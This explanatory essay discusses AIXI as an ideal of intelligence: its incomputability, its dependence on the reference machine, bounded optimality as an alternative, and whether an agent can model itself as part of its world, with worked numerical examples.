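*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Legg, Hutter, Cole Wyeth and others, uses AIXI as an upper limit rather than a blueprint. It places AI systems on a scale based on Legg-Hutter intelligence, where human-level AI is near the median person and superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years.

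The report lists the incomputability of both AIXI and the scale as a fundamental problem of the theory. It also says that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and compares it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine.

Incomputability counts little against AIXI as an ideal. No agent can exceed AIXI's score, and computable agents that look up their first moves in a table can get as close to that score as we like.

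Measuring a particular agent is harder. For a computable agent, a program can compute a lower bound on its score by adding up the rewards it is certain to receive, and an upper bound by also tracking the rewards it is certain to miss. The bounds never meet, because some programs in the mixture stop printing for good and the calculation can never confirm that they have. Suppose agents A and B have true scores of 0.62 and 0.55, and these programs keep B's upper bound at least 0.10 above its true score. B's upper bound then never falls below 0.65, which is higher than A's true score, so this calculation can never confirm that A is better.

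Dependence on the reference machine is a more serious weakness. On some machines, an agent that does nothing scores almost as highly as AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* recognises that the choice of machine may matter in practice and does not use the score literally. It adds that a specialised learning algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, since AIXI is optimal only on average. A fair comparison also has to give both systems the same training data.

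### Should an ideal agent have limited resources?

Some critics think that unlimited computation removes the problem that intelligence solves. Pei Wang, who developed the reasoning system NARS, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this view, an intelligent system has limited memory and processing power, must respond in real time and may face a new task at any moment. AIXI starts with insufficient knowledge but has unlimited computing resources.

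Imitating AIXI can therefore be a mistake. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for finding the two large prime factors of a number, and a helper offers the answer in exchange for 0.1 of that reward. Once AIXI knows the rules, it declines the offer because it can calculate the factors itself. An agent with limited time should accept, since it earns 0.9 with the helper and probably nothing without.

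Leike and Hutter argue for ignoring such limits at first because unlimited computation would make chess and Go trivial, but predicting the stock market, driving a car or babysitting would still seem difficult. Ignoring the limits separates the problem of learning from the problem of computing. This division is sensible, but the helper example shows that solutions to the two problems do not always combine. An agent with limited computation may need a different policy, not just a rougher version of AIXI's.

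Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed an alternative ideal in 1995, bounded optimality. Instead of asking for the best action, they ask for the best program p that can run on a given machine C in a given environment E:

p* = argmax_p V(p, C, E).

The value V includes the consequences of thinking for too long. Suppose an agent can look one, two or three steps ahead, and each additional step takes four times as long:

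| Steps of lookahead | Value of the chosen move | Cost of the delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

A bounded-optimal program looks two steps ahead, although looking three steps ahead finds a better move.

Russell and Subramanian also consider a weaker standard, under which a program may need a machine that is faster by a constant factor. This standard can be met even when the deadline is unknown. If we have the best program for every possible deadline, we can run the ones for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on seconds, one after another. They finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds, so whenever the deadline comes after the first second, the last program to finish was designed for more than a quarter of the time that has passed. If more time never leads to a worse answer, this series on a machine four times as fast does at least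 as well as the best program for the actual deadline, whereas limit-computable AIXI offers no such guarantee.

Bounded optimality does not always avoid incomputability, because the designer's task of choosing a nearly optimal program can itself be incomputable. Only finitely many programs fit into a finite memory, so if the environment is known and computable, and rewards are discounted, the designer can calculate each program's value closely enough to choose a nearly optimal one. But a designer who does not know the environment needs a prior. If the prior is AIXI's mixture ξ, a program can only approach each candidate's value in the limit. On the machine where ε-optimal AIXI solves the halting problem, no program can find a nearly optimal candidate for every memory size and tolerance, because such a program could also produce the tables of AIXI's first moves, which could be used to decide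 whether programs halt.

Bounded optimality is the better standard for judging a finished design because it takes the machine into account. But it does not provide a prior, and which design it favors depends on the computer. AIXI's mixture is one candidate for the prior, and AIXItl attempts to choose a program by bounded optimality, using proofs instead of true values.

### Would more computing power make AIXI part of its world?

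AIXI's actions come from outside the environment, and nothing in the environment calculates them. A real robot's computer is part of the world, so it can overheat or break, and people can alter it.

More computing power does not remove this difference. A version of AIXI with a halting oracle could consider environments that use the same oracle, including some that contain ordinary ε-optimal AIXI. But the new agent would be missing from its own hypotheses for the same reason. Reflective oracles avoid this regress by answering certain questions randomly, not by adding computing power.

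Even an agent that includes itself among its hypotheses can be wrong about its own future if it plans as AIXI does, because the Bellman equation assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step. Suppose that action α gives a reward of 0.6 now and action β gives 0.5. At the next step, the right action gives 1 and the wrong one gives 0. But α overheats the processor, so an agent that takes α will then choose between the right and wrong actions at random. The agent still prefers α, because it plans as if it will choose the right action next.

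| First action | Total reward AIXI expects | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| β | 1.5 | 1.5 |

AIXI takes α. More computation would make its calculation of 1.6 more precise, but the figure would still be wrong.

AIXI can learn about some kinds of damage. If α damages the robot's motors instead of its processor, the environment stops responding to the agent's commands. AIXI's mixture includes environments that behave like this, so it can learn to avoid α. Defenders suggest extending this to the processor by recording the actions the robot performs. If these differ from the actions the agent would have chosen, the agent can learn that the world affects its choices.

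Self-AIXI also predicts its own later actions. If it correctly predicts that it will choose at random after α, it expects 1.1 from α and takes β instead. But it has to learn this from experience, and no agent can learn from damage that destroys it. A designer could add a penalty for minor damage, much as pain teaches animals to avoid serious injury, but would have to know in advance which kinds of damage matter.

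Critics also ask how AIXI would negotiate with someone who could read its program. Exact AIXI has no program, so the question applies only to approximations such as AIXItl. Two approximations may choose the same actions but have different programs, and an opponent who reads those programs may treat them differently. AIXI's definition gives no reason to prefer one program to the other, because it ranks policies only by the rewards their actions bring.
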